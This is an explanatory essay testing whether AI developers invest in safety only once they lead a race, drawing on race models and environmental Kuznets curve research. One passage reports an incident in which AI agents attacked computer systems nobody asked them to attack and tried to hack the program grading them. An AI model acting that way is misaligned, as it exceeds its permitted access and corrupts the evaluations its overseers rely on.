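# Do AI developers invest in safety only once they are ahead?

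## What the hypothesis says and what would count against it

The safety Kuznets curve is the hypothesis that AI developers, whether companies or countries, neglect safety while they are catching up with a rival and invest in it once they lead, so that the risk each creates first rises and then falls. The name comes from the environmental Kuznets curve, the claim that pollution rises with income per person up to a point and then falls. No standard literature uses the name this way. The nearest existing term is the "existential risk Kuznets curve", which *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies to a whole society that spends more on safety as it grows richer.

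### Two companies, two versions

Suppose there are two companies, Alder and Birch. Alder is the leader, meaning it has the most capable model, and Birch, the follower, is nine months behind. Alder gives 10 percent of its computing power to safety effort, which means any money, staff, computing power or time that goes into making AI less dangerous. Birch gives 2 percent and spends the rest on catching up. Three years later, Birch is nine months ahead. If the hypothesis holds, Birch now raises its share towards Alder's original 10 percent, and the risk from its models, which grew the whole time it was catching up, begins to shrink.

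The position and wealth versions of the hypothesis make different predictions about a company that loses the lead, as Alder did. In the position version, safety effort depends on being ahead of rivals, so Alder would cut its 10 percent and try to catch up. In the wealth version, safety effort depends on a developer's own wealth or technology, whatever its rivals have. Alder is richer than it was three years ago and its models are better, so it would keep its 10 percent or go higher. The two versions make the same prediction about Birch because it grew richer and took the lead in the same years.

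The wealth version comes from economics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes growth models in which a society that keeps getting wealthier will "pivot to safety". Each further unit of consumption adds less to people's welfare, while survival keeps its value, so at some point people accept slower growth for a better chance of staying alive. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, applies the idea to a single company in its essay *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. If faster progress brings a developer diminishing returns, anything that makes the developer more powerful leads it to spend more on safety. The position version appears in the same essay, which describes a "rushed" developer that would like to be careful but has a competitor a year behind it.

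Anthropic has put the position version into its own rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One commitment applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy also allows for pausing in other circumstances, and a second commitment does not require a lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match them and delay until it does.

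"Significant lead" needs a measure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling paper on agreements to restrain AI, distinguishes calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from catch-up time, the number of months the leader could stop and still stay ahead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catch-up time is presumably longer because a follower moves faster while it has a leader to copy. It is also the better measure for the position version of the hypothesis, because it is the time a leader can spend on safety without losing its place.

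Being narrowly ahead may make no difference. The political scientist Allan Dafoe describes competitive pressure as the amount by which an actor's chance of winning rises with each further unit it invests in winning. An actor faces no such pressure when it is so far ahead or behind that effort changes nothing, and the pressure can be intense when rivals are close. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* reports a similar pattern from a formal model, with more safety when one actor has an overwhelming advantage and less when competitors are evenly matched. If this is right, Birch should be no more careful two weeks ahead than two weeks behind, and a company hopelessly far behind should face as little pressure as one comfortably ahead. A test that only sorts companies into "first" and "the rest" would miss the effect of the size of the gap.

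### Effort and remaining risk

A Kuznets curve is a claim about damage, which depends on more than safety effort. Suppose, as an arbitrary example, that Birch's yearly hazard rate (the probability of a catastrophe in a year, given that none has happened yet) is proportional to the square of its models' capability divided by its safety effort. If capability grows fivefold and effort tenfold, the hazard rate rises to 25/10, or 2.5, times its original level. With that growth in capability, effort would have to grow more than 25-fold for the hazard rate to fall. Birch could therefore invest heavily in safety after taking the lead, as the hypothesis predicts, and still become more dangerous every year.

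"Effort" is also ambiguous. If Birch's total budget grows from $1 billion to $20 billion and its safety budget from $20 million to $200 million, safety spending has grown tenfold in dollars but halved as a share of the budget, from 2 percent to 1 percent. Whether this looks like progress or neglect depends on whether effort is judged by the number of safety researchers or by the priority Birch gives to safety.

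More safety effort can also fail to reduce risk for a less obvious reason. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to deploy a risky technology and find risk compensation. A safety improvement makes a given version of the technology less dangerous, which encourages the states to deploy a more powerful and more dangerous version than they otherwise would. Total risk can rise as a result, though past a certain level of safety, further improvements do reduce it. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lets users explore whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems.

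A pause also does not reduce risk immediately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models disaster as possible whenever the most capable system is ahead of current safety knowledge, so the risk remains during a pause until safety knowledge catches up.

### Three readings of "only"

The question "do AI developers invest in safety only once they are ahead?" can be read as at least three different claims, and evidence against one may not count against another.

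**Leaders invest more in safety than followers, on average.** Some followers may still be careful and some leaders careless. Comparing developers at one date gives some evidence on this claim, but safety investment can also affect who leads. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a forum post, argues that without regulation cautious labs adopt safety measures and slow down while reckless ones pull ahead. If so, the comparison would show leaders doing less on safety than followers, even if every leader did more than it would have done when behind.

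One reading of the hypothesis is that **only leaders invest** in safety. A single clear follower that invests early is enough to refute this, so it is the easiest reading to test and the most likely to be false. The follower must be behind on any reasonable measure of capability, and its investment must go beyond what a working product needs, so teaching a chatbot not to insult customers would hardly count. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* makes this distinction when it describes companies in a race, which might pay for the basic measures that make an AI usable at all and have little time for longer-term concerns.

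**Safety investment rises after a developer takes the lead.** Testing this requires data on Birch before and after it overtakes Alder, and on Alder over the same months. If Birch's safety share rises from 2 to 8 percent after it overtakes, and Alder's rises by as much in the same half-year, the change in position probably had little to do with it. Timing can also mislead, because a follower that expects to lead soon may start hiring safety staff early.

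### Why a lead might matter

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what careful development requires: curating data, testing systems, studying their effects on society, sometimes doing new research, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. If the same resources could have produced a less constrained system sooner, caution slows the developer down, which matters most where being first is worth a lot. The hypothesis depends largely on this trade-off between safety and speed. The trade-off is weaker in markets where latecomers do well by learning from the pioneer, and Askell and colleagues concede that AI may not have a first-mover advantage. Some companies clearly believe in the trade-off, though. In February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic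 dropped a pledge to pause if capabilities far outstripped safety research, and an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The leader can then delay for months to work on safety and still be first. Askell and colleagues note that in a race without a finishing line, the further ahead the front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium of this kind, in which the follower always races and the leader may stop and wait.

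A leader may also have more to lose from a disaster. In that model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so the leader loses more. But a leader also has more to lose from being overtaken, which pushes it to move faster.

The underlying problem is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. A car with faulty brakes can injure pedestrians who never bought it, and a major AI accident could harm a large part of society that has no dealings with the developer. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model a firm that pays for only part of the harm its system causes. Even for a monopolist, the most profitable time to deploy is the best time for society only if the ratio of unpaid harm to liability equals the ratio of consumers' gains to profit. If the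 firm pays for a tenth of the harm, unpaid harm is nine times its liability, so its timing is right for society only if consumers gain nine times its profit. If they gain less, the firm will tend to deploy too early.

But the externality applies to both Alder and Birch, so it explains why both might underinvest and does little to explain why the follower would underinvest more. A leader with a billion users might bear more of the harm it causes, because more of the people harmed would be its own customers. That would be a reason to expect care from big companies, which is closer to the wealth version of the hypothesis than to the position version.

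### Other reasons for effort to rise

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and has had two profitable quarters in a row. These facts fit both versions of the hypothesis. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives other reasons for a slowdown. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. He also cites, as an example of what could go wrong, an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier,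 Part 2*, adds that his own work on AI risk goes back to 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Growing capability, the incident and Amodei's own beliefs would therefore each explain the appeal. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX also responded favourably. The position version would not lead us to expect this of followers, although a follower has an obvious interest in a slowdown that binds the leader.

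Customers and regulators could also explain why a developer invests in safety. Buyers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one will pay more for the safe one, but Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of complex AI systems can tell. They argue that drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, despite the value of reaching the market early, because regulation, liability and market forces have made safety failures costly to the companies themselves. However, Redwood Research warns that a developer under pressure from regulators, the public or its own poorly informed staff will do what satisfies them, which may do little to make its systems safer.

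The last explanation is that followers spend less because they can read about safeguards that a leader has to invent. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is markedly better and that it could adopt at similar or lower cost. Choi and colleagues describe a related kind of free-riding, in which a firm delays its own release and lets a rival's customers discover whether the technology is safe. Copying makes the hypothesis harder to test because it produces the same spending pattern as the position version, with followers spending little and leaders spending a lot. The two explanations differ only in the remaining risk, which is fairly low for a follower that copies well and high for one that cuts corners.

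The table gives each explanation's prediction for safety effort when the order changes and nothing else does, except where a row names another cause.

| Explanation | An actor takes the lead | An actor loses the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Position version | Effort rises once the lead is comfortable | Effort falls |
| Wealth version | No change from rank; effort follows its own wealth or technology | Effort holds, or rises if it is still growing richer |
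| More capable models need more work | Effort rises with its own models, perhaps before it overtakes | Effort holds or rises |
| Founders' beliefs | No change | No change |
| Customers' demands | Effort rises if it wins cautious customers | Effort falls only if those customers leave |
| Regulation | Effort changes when the rules do | The same |
| Accidents | Effort jumps after an incident, whoever leads | The same |
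| Cheap copying | Effort rises, as nobody is left to copy | Effort falls, with little added risk |

Most of these explanations are consistent with safety effort rising at a company that has just taken the lead, since capability, income and public attention tend to grow together, but far fewer imply that effort would fall at a company that has just fallen behind. If a former leader kept up its safety effort long after falling behind, that would be strong evidence against the position version. A rich developer that neglected safety for years would count against the wealth version.

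Rank may also matter less than the number of competitors. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which every firm gives a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms enter. Alder and Birch could then both reduce their safety effort when a third company enters, even if the same company stays ahead.

### Which research bears on the question

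The most direct evidence is records of what AI companies and governments spent, published and delayed, compared with their position in the race at the time. This evidence is thin because few developers have ever led and fewer have changed places. Experiments can assign positions far more freely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. That finding is exploratory, and the participants were individuals playing for small sums.

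Formal models of races show what follows from stated assumptions about leads, rivals and shared danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces these models back to work on patent races from 1979 onwards. It also discusses a separate body of growth economics that weighs technological progress against catastrophic risk. The race models mostly concern the position version of the hypothesis, and the growth models the wealth version. Other industries and earlier technology races provide real cases of leaders and followers, but they apply to AI only by analogy. The same is true of environmental economics, where researchers have spent decades testing whether harms first rise and then fall as economies develop.

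## The environmental Kuznets curve, its critics and the tests they left behind

### From inequality to pollution

In 1955 the economist Simon Kuznets proposed that income inequality first widens and then narrows as a country industrialises. Early on, people with money find plenty to invest in, while workers arriving from the countryside hold down wages in the cities. Later, once most workers have moved and education matters more, the gap narrows. Plotted against income per person, inequality would form an upside-down U. Kuznets warned repeatedly that the data were fragile and came from a short and unusual stretch of history, but his biographer Robert Fogel noted that other economists treated the idea as a law.

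One later objection to the inequality curve applies to any curve of this kind. Many middle-income countries in the data were in Latin America, where inequality has long been high for historical reasons. A chart of countries at one date therefore has a hump in the middle, even if inequality never rose and then fell in any single country as it grew richer. When researchers allowed for this, the hump tended to disappear.

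Economists applied the idea to pollution during a debate about trade. Critics of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) said that the growth it brought would damage Mexico's environment, and in 1991 the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger answered that growth would improve it. *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (Stern, 2015) describes their evidence. Grossman and Krueger compared readings of sulfur dioxide, fine smoke and suspended particles from monitoring stations in cities around the world with national income per person. Sulfur dioxide and smoke rose with income up to about $4,000 to $5,000 per person, roughly Mexico's level at the time, and then fell. Suspended particles fell as income rose, even among poor countries.

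In a later, broader study, *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1994), Grossman and Krueger also looked at river basins, including the heavy metals in them. They found that most indicators got worse at first as income rose and then improved, with most turning points coming before income reached $8,000 per person.

The World Bank popularised the curve in its *World Development Report* of 1992. The economist Wilfred Beckerman went further, writing that "the best – and probably the only – way" for most countries to get a decent environment was to become rich. But Nemat Shafik's research for the Bank's report had found several different patterns. Lack of clean water and sanitation fell steadily as incomes rose. Local air pollution rose and then fell, with turning points at incomes between $3,000 and $4,000. Municipal waste and carbon dioxide per person kept rising with income, river quality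 got worse, and deforestation had no relation to income.

The Bank's report also mistakenly suggested that further growth would reduce sulfur dioxide and deforestation. Some early studies had put the peak for both near the world's average income, but a minority of rich people pulls that average up, so most people lived in countries well short of the peak. When researchers projected the estimated curves forward, global damage kept rising for a long time.

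### The regression and its turning point

The usual equation is

ln E = a + b ln Y − c (ln Y)²

where E is pollution per person (or the concentration of a pollutant in the air), Y is income per person and ln is the natural logarithm. In most studies a differs from country to country, because some countries are dirtier than others at any income, and a further term for each year captures whatever affects all countries at once.

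With logarithms on both sides, the slope of the curve is the percentage change in pollution that goes with a 1 percent rise in income. Differentiating the right-hand side with respect to ln Y gives that slope as b − 2c ln Y. If b and c are both positive, the slope is positive at low incomes and shrinks as income grows. It reaches zero where ln Y = b/2c, so the turning point is

Y* = exp(b/2c).

Suppose b = 9 and c = 0.5. The turning point is then exp(9), or an income of about 8,100. At an income of 3,000, ln Y is about 8 and the slope is about 1, so 1 percent more income brings about 1 percent more pollution. At 20,000, ln Y is about 9.9, and 1 percent more income brings about 0.9 percent less pollution.

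The exponential makes this turning point very sensitive to small errors in the coefficients. If b stays at 9 and c is 0.45 instead of 0.5, the turning point is exp(10), or about 22,000. If c is 0.4, it is about 77,000. A country with an income of 15,000 would be well past the peak if c is 0.5 and far below it if c is 0.4. A critic and a defender of the curve could therefore have similar estimates of the coefficients but disagree about whether growth will raise or lower pollution in that country.

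### Why pollution might turn down

Economists split the effect of growth on pollution into three parts. The scale effect is the extra pollution from producing more of everything in the same way. The composition effect comes from a change in what an economy produces, typically a shift from heavy industry to services. The technique effect comes from producing the same things more cleanly, by using less fuel per unit of output or capturing the pollutant before it escapes.

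Suppose output triples, the shift towards services cuts pollution by 20 percent, and cleaner methods cut what is left by 70 percent. Pollution ends at 3 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.72 times its original level. If cleaner methods cut only 50 percent, pollution ends at 1.2 times its original level.

Stern surveys studies that estimate the three effects separately. They attribute most reductions in pollution to technique, especially to measures aimed at the pollutant itself, and less on average to shifts between industries. Rich countries therefore became cleaner mainly by changing how they made things, under increasingly strict regulation, rather than by moving from steel to banking. For AI, more capable and more widely used models are the scale effect, and safety effort is the main source of the technique effect. In the earlier example, Birch increased its safety effort tenfold and still became more dangerous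 because the scale effect was larger than the technique effect.

Theorists have asked when a society would choose to let pollution fall. Stern reports Pasten and Figueroa's result that, in a simple class of models, pollution rises as the economy grows if and only if 1/σ > η. σ measures how easily producers can replace polluting inputs with others, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If σ is 0.5 and η is 1.5, then 1/σ is 2 and pollution rises. If η rises to 2.5 as people become richer, pollution falls. If both numbers stay fixed, pollution moves in only one direction, so a rise followed by a fall requires tastes or technology to change.

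These models usually assume that polluters already pay the full cost of the damage, which Stern finds implausible. Nancy Stokey's model instead assumes that countries adopt no environmental policy until they reach a threshold income, but many developing countries have already adopted such policies.

### Policy, and damage that lasts

In 1995 Kenneth Arrow and ten co-authors made two objections to using the curve as a guide to policy. One was that growth is "no substitute" for environmental policy, as Torras and Boyce (1998) report. A country can become cleaner as it gets richer because its government passed a clean air law, and another country that grows without such a law may stay dirty.

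Defenders of the curve could answer that growth reduces pollution through policy. The World Bank had argued that rising incomes increase both the demand for a clean environment and the money available to pay for it, and early supporters of the curve listed regulation among its causes. This answer is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that pollution falls automatically as incomes rise. Anything that stops public demand from becoming policy, such as a government that ignores the people exposed to pollution, also stops the fall. Torras and Boyce suspect that the distribution of power is central to the link between income and pollution.

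Arrow and his co-authors also objected that "grow first, clean up later" assumes the damage done while a country gets richer never becomes bad enough to stop growth or lower incomes permanently. If the damage can get that bad, a country that rushes through the dirty phase may never reach the clean one.

Harm can also keep building up after emissions start to fall. Suppose a lake can break down 8 tonnes of waste a year, and a town's discharge rises from 5 tonnes a year to 20 and then falls to 12. The discharge is past its peak, but the lake still gains 4 tonnes of waste every year.

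How much this matters depends on the pollutant. Smoke leaves the air soon after the chimneys stop producing it, so a city that cleans up late still gets clean air, although the smoke will already have killed people. Carbon dioxide can stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years. Arrow's second objection is therefore fairly weak for the city air pollutants that Grossman and Krueger first studied, but strong for climate change. It is stronger still for an AI catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples a society, because no richer and more careful society would follow.

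### Fragile estimates

When income is the only explanatory variable in the equation, its estimated effect includes the effects of anything that changes with it, such as fuels, laws and industries, which tend to differ between rich and poor countries. Letting the constant a vary by country removes the effects of differences that never change, but not of those that change as a country gets richer.

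A standard check for this is to estimate the equation by two common methods, which should give similar answers if the factors it leaves out have nothing to do with income. When Stern and Michael Common studied sulfur emissions, the answers differed significantly. Their estimate of the turning point also depended heavily on which countries they included. It was $9,000 per person for the mostly rich members of the OECD alone, and above $100,000 for a wider range of countries.

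Many researchers responded by adding variables such as political freedom, trade or the mix of industries. Most of these were statistically significant, but testing them one at a time brings back the original problem, since the estimated effect of each can include the effects of the others. Stern sees no robust conclusions in this work. Stern's earlier survey, *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2004), more bluntly described the curve's results as having a "very flimsy statistical foundation".

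Time is perhaps the most important omitted factor. Cleaner technology and stricter standards spread to countries at many income levels, so pollution can fall even in a country whose economy is not growing. Stern estimates that sulfur emissions per person fell by about 1 percent a year in a typical country with no growth, and that each 1 percent of growth added about 0.85 percent. By these figures, emissions per person would fall slightly in a rich country growing at 1 percent a year and rise by about 4 percent a year in a middle-income country growing at 6 percent.

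Growth increases pollution in both middle-income and rich countries. Emissions fall in the rich country because it is growing slowly enough for the yearly improvement to more than offset the effect of growth. On a chart this looks like an environmental Kuznets curve, with pollution rising in middle-income countries and falling in rich ones.

In William Brock and M. Scott Taylor's Green Solow growth model, every country always spends the same share of its output on reducing pollution. Poorer countries grow quickly at first and their emissions rise, then growth slows and emissions level off or fall. Stern doubts that the model describes history well, since poor countries have not in general grown faster than rich ones. The possibility is still a serious one for AI, because a developer that is catching up, with a leader to copy, may well improve its models faster than one at the front. The risk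 it poses could rise during catch-up and fall afterwards even if it always gave safety the same share of its budget, so such a rise and fall would not show that the developer had changed its priorities.

Herman Vollebergh and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that when most countries get richer over time, the data alone cannot determine how much of a change in emissions is due to income and how much to time. Researchers therefore have to make an assumption to separate the two. The standard equation assumes that each year affects every country equally, while Vollebergh and colleagues assumed this only within pairs of similar countries. They found that sulfur and carbon dioxide emissions both rise with income at all income levels, and that time has had a large downward effect on sulfur emissions since the mid-1970s.

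The data behind the original curve were fragile too. Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson (2002), in *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve*, began by exactly reproducing the sulfur dioxide result from Grossman and Krueger's 1995 article, using the same 1,352 readings from 42 countries. Pollution peaked at an income of $4,000 per person, fell until about $13,500, and then began to rise again. The equation included the cube of income as well as its square, which allowed the curve to turn twice.

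They then repeated the exercise with a corrected version of the database. The agencies that ran it had revised many old readings and removed duplicates, which made up 76 of the 488 smoke readings in the original. The sulfur dioxide readings that they could match between the two versions had a correlation of only 0.75. With the same cities, years and equation, the curve turned nearly upside down. Pollution now fell until income reached about $7,000, rose until about $13,700 and then fell again. With all the available data, from 1971 to 1992, the peak moved to about $20,000.

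Harbaugh and colleagues also tried other reasonable versions of the equation, such as using a longer history of income or adding trade and democracy, and the shape of the curve changed again. Correcting the data made less difference to the other two pollutants they studied. Smoke still rose and then fell with income, peaking at about $6,000, and suspended particles fell steadily with income in both the old and the corrected data.

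The range of estimates is very wide, even allowing for the fact that the studies use dollars of different years.

| Pollutant | Data | Source | Turning point, income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide in city air | Original readings, 1977–1988 | Grossman and Krueger, 1995 version | $4,000 |
| Sulfur dioxide in city air | Corrected readings, same cities and years | Harbaugh and colleagues | $13,741 |
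| Sulfur dioxide in city air | All readings, 1971–1992 | Harbaugh and colleagues | $20,081 |
| Sulfur dioxide emissions | 100 countries, 1971–2005 | Stern | $101,000 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 134 countries, 1971–2010 | Stern | $2.6 million |
| Fine particles in the air | 135 countries, 1990–2010 | Stern | $7,018 |

The last row gives the curve its strongest support. Stern, one of its most persistent critics, finds that concentrations of fine particles rise and then fall as income grows, although the turning point is very uncertain, with a standard error of about $5,400. Grossman and Krueger also studied concentrations in the air, while most of the later failures to find the curve concern total emissions. Both results can be right, because industry and people first crowd into a few cities as a country develops and later spread out, so the air in those cities can improve while the country's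 total emissions rise.

### Trends that only look related

A separate statistical problem is that income and emissions both tend to drift upwards for decades, so they can appear related even when neither affects the other. Suppose two people each toss a coin once a day and keep a running total, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails. The totals are unrelated, but each wanders far from zero for long periods, and over any particular year the two will often appear to move together. Economists call a series that accumulates random steps "integrated", and an apparent relationship between two unrelated integrated series a "spurious regression". Verbeke and De Clercq simulated large numbers of unrelated integrated series, tested them for an inverted U, and found one in 40 percent of the cases.

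The usual remedy is to test for cointegration, meaning that two series each drift over time but keep a stable long-run relationship. Many papers on the environmental Kuznets curve ran such tests. *The Carbon Kuznets Curve* (Wagner 2006), a working paper published in a journal in 2008, argued that they had used the wrong ones.

The environmental Kuznets curve includes both the logarithm of income and its square. The standard tests are for variables whose yearly changes behave the same way in every year. The logarithm of income may be such a variable, but then its square is not. Suppose x is an integrated series that changes each year by a random step ε, which behaves the same way in every year. The yearly change in x² is then ε² + 2εx, where x is the previous year's value, so its typical size grows as x moves further from zero.

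Wagner also objected that the tests in use assumed each country's income and emissions moved independently of every other country's, which is hard to believe when countries share recessions and oil prices. The tests also performed badly on short series. With 107 countries and only 13 years of data, Wagner found that a researcher could choose a test to "support any desired result" about whether the series were integrated or cointegrated. Using a method that allowed for the squared term and for links between countries, Wagner found no sign of an inverted U for carbon dioxide.

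Wagner (2015), in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve, Cointegration and Nonlinearity*, observed that the literature still ignored the problem with powers of integrated series. Better tests were available by then, and they supported a stable relationship in only some of the 19 countries Wagner examined. A carbon curve may therefore exist in particular countries, but these results undermine the claim of a general one.

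The same error is unusually easy to make with AI data. Computing power, revenue, staff numbers, safety publications and reported incidents have all risen together, so almost any two will correlate, whether or not one affects the other. The data also cover far fewer years than Wagner's.

### What counts as a turning point

For years many researchers accepted an inverted U if the squared term was negative and statistically significant and the estimated peak fell within the range of the data. Jo Thori Lind and Halvor Mehlum argued in 2010 that this test is too weak. A curve that rises steeply and then flattens also produces a negative squared term, and the fitted peak can fall just inside the data by accident. They proposed accepting an inverted U only if the slope is clearly positive at the lowest income in the data and clearly negative at the highest.

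In the earlier example, the slope is 9 − ln Y and the peak is at 8,100. If incomes in the data run from 1,000 to 40,000, the slope goes from about +2.1 to −1.6. With a standard error of 0.3 at each end, the curve passes the test easily. But if the richest country has an income of 10,000, the slope there is only −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. The data then show no clear fall, even though the peak is inside their range and the squared term may be highly significant.

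In 2014 Chow and Li claimed conclusive evidence for a carbon dioxide curve because their squared income term was highly significant. Stern calculated that their estimates implied an average turning point of $378,000 per person, and emissions rose with income throughout their data. The last sulfur dioxide estimate from Harbaugh and colleagues has a milder form of the same problem, since its peak of about $20,000 is above the highest income in the data, about $18,000.

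A defender can reply that failing the test does not disprove the curve, because perhaps no country has become rich enough yet. That is logically sound, but it turns a claim about what happens into a forecast, which needs some other support. Passing the test does not prove the curve either, because two unrelated trending series can also pass.

### Moving pollution elsewhere

A country can also clean its own air by importing the dirty goods it used to make. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules push polluting industries towards countries with weaker ones. If this explained the curve, pollution would have fallen in rich countries only by moving elsewhere, and the last countries to grow rich would have nowhere to send their polluting industries.

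Stricter pollution rules in one country can move pollution to another, as happened with battery recycling. In 2009 US regulators tightened the limit on lead in the air, which made it more expensive to recover lead from old car batteries in the United States. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found in 2022 that the health of newborns then got worse within two miles of Mexican recycling plants. Free trade, which Grossman and Krueger had defended as good for Mexico's environment, also made it easier to send the lead there.

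Still, offshoring probably explains little of the total improvement in rich countries. Stern cites several studies that find at most a weak role for it. Critics often cite the pollution emitted in making a rich country's imports, which can overstate how much offshoring reduced pollution at home. Suppose a factory in a poor country emits 10 tonnes making goods that a factory in a rich country could have made while emitting 4. By importing them, the rich country avoids only 4 tonnes at home. The other 6 come from dirtier methods in the poor country and don't help explain why the rich country became cleaner.

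The hypothesis therefore makes one claim about where factories go and another about why rich countries became cleaner, and the first has better support. Using data on 111 countries, Chiappini and Gerard reported in 2025 that weaker environmental regulation was associated with more foreign investment, particularly in emerging economies. Weak rules can attract some dirty industry even if most of the clean-up in rich countries came from better methods at home.

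### Smoke, carbon and the next pollutant

The evidence that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer is better for local air pollution than for carbon dioxide. One possible explanation is who benefits from reducing each. Smoke harms the people who live near it, who are often the same people who vote for the government, work in the factory or pay for the filters, so a country that reduces its smoke gets most of the benefit. It gets very little of the benefit from reducing its carbon dioxide, which does a little harm to everyone, mostly in other countries and later decades. But the difference could also be due to cost, since filters for smoke are much cheaper than replacing a country's energy supply.

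AI risks differ in the same way. A chatbot that insults its users drives customers away, so its developer has a reason to fix it at any stage of the race. But the developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. If AI risks follow the environmental pattern, those that drive customers away are more likely to fall as developers grow richer than the risk of catastrophe is, and evidence about them should not count as evidence about catastrophic risk.

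Poorer countries also sometimes cut pollution before they become rich. By the early 1990s, most rich countries had greatly reduced the lead in their petrol, and so had many poor ones. Lead levels varied much more among poor countries than among rich ones, so low income made neglect possible but not inevitable. *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* notes that developing countries sometimes adopt rich countries' standards after a short delay and sometimes do better than some rich countries. Once someone has developed a cheap solution, followers don't need to be rich to use it. Whether this applies to AI depends on how many safety methods are as easy to copy as unleaded petrol.

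Even a real fall in one pollutant may be weak evidence about total harm. As rich countries reduced the particles in their air, the main concern moved to sulfur and nitrogen oxides and then to carbon dioxide. A researcher could find an inverted U for each of the older pollutants and miss the one that was growing at the time. One reply is that the new pollutant may be less harmful than the old one, so that a country with cleaner air and more carbon dioxide is better off on balance. That could be true, but showing it requires a common measure of harm, such as years of life lost, rather than a separate chart for each pollutant.

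### Where the debate stands

Researchers still disagree about whether carbon dioxide emissions follow the curve. Amoroso, García-Martos and Koopman (2026), in *A Dynamic Nonlinear Panel Decomposition Model for the Global Environmental Kuznets Curve*, survey the recent literature and describe the evidence as mixed. A 2022 review by Leal and Marques concluded that results depend heavily on the equation, the variables and the sample. Bennedsen and colleagues used neural networks to avoid assuming a particular shape for the curve, and found patterns that differed between regions. Castle and Hendry object to the whole approach, arguing that burning fossil fuels causes emissions and that economic growth does not have to.

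Amoroso and colleagues then offer a new defence of the curve. They replace the squared term with the difference between two S-shaped curves, one for the rise in emissions as a country industrialises and another for the later green transition. They also give each country its own slowly changing trend, to capture events that have little to do with the curve. For example, France's emissions fell after it built nuclear power stations, and Britain's fell when it switched from coal to gas. Neither country made these changes because it had become rich enough to care about the climate.

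When they left these trends out, the errors drifted over time in nearly every country, as expected from Wagner's criticism. With the trends included, they found a common curve for 15 large economies between 1980 and 2019. Emissions peaked at an income of about $30,000 per person in European countries and about $44,000 elsewhere, in 2021 dollars. The S-shaped curves also stay within fixed limits however far income drifts, which avoids the specific problem with squaring income.

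This is a serious answer to Wagner, but it has two weaknesses. The fall comes from the rich countries, and when Amoroso and colleagues looked at the seven emerging economies alone, the peak lay just beyond the incomes those countries had reached. The claim that India or Indonesia will follow the same path therefore rests largely on the assumption that all 15 countries share one curve.

The result also depends on a limit that the researchers placed on how freely the trends could vary. Without the limit, the model fitted the data more closely, but the trends accounted for almost all the variation and the researchers could no longer identify a separate effect of income. They justify the limit by arguing that technology changes gradually, and the results are fairly stable once the limit is strict enough. Still, the evidence for the curve rests partly on that assumption, so a reader who thinks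 that technology and policy can change abruptly has less reason to accept the result.

The case for an environmental Kuznets curve is therefore strongest for some local air pollutants and much weaker for carbon dioxide. Researchers testing for a safety Kuznets curve would have fewer actors to study, shorter records and no agreed measure of risk.

### Six tests for AI safety

1. Follow the same developer over time. A chart of today's companies, with capability on one axis and a safety score on the other, can slope upwards even if no company has ever moved along it.

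2. Remove what changed for everyone, such as new laws, new methods or public alarm, by comparing the developer with others whose positions stayed the same.

3. Look for a true turning point. Risk has to fall clearly at a size of lead, or a level of wealth, that some developer has actually reached. A slower rise is not enough, and neither is a peak that lies beyond all the data.

4. Count the risk that moves to others. A leader that stops some dangerous work has reduced total risk only if contractors, customers or rivals do not take it over.

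5. Count new risks along with old ones. Fewer offensive answers from chatbots would not make up for a growing danger from AI agents that break into computer systems.

6. Add up the risk before the turn. With a hazard rate of 1 percent a year for 20 years, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 18 percent, even if the rate then falls to zero.

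## Growth models in which richer societies buy more safety

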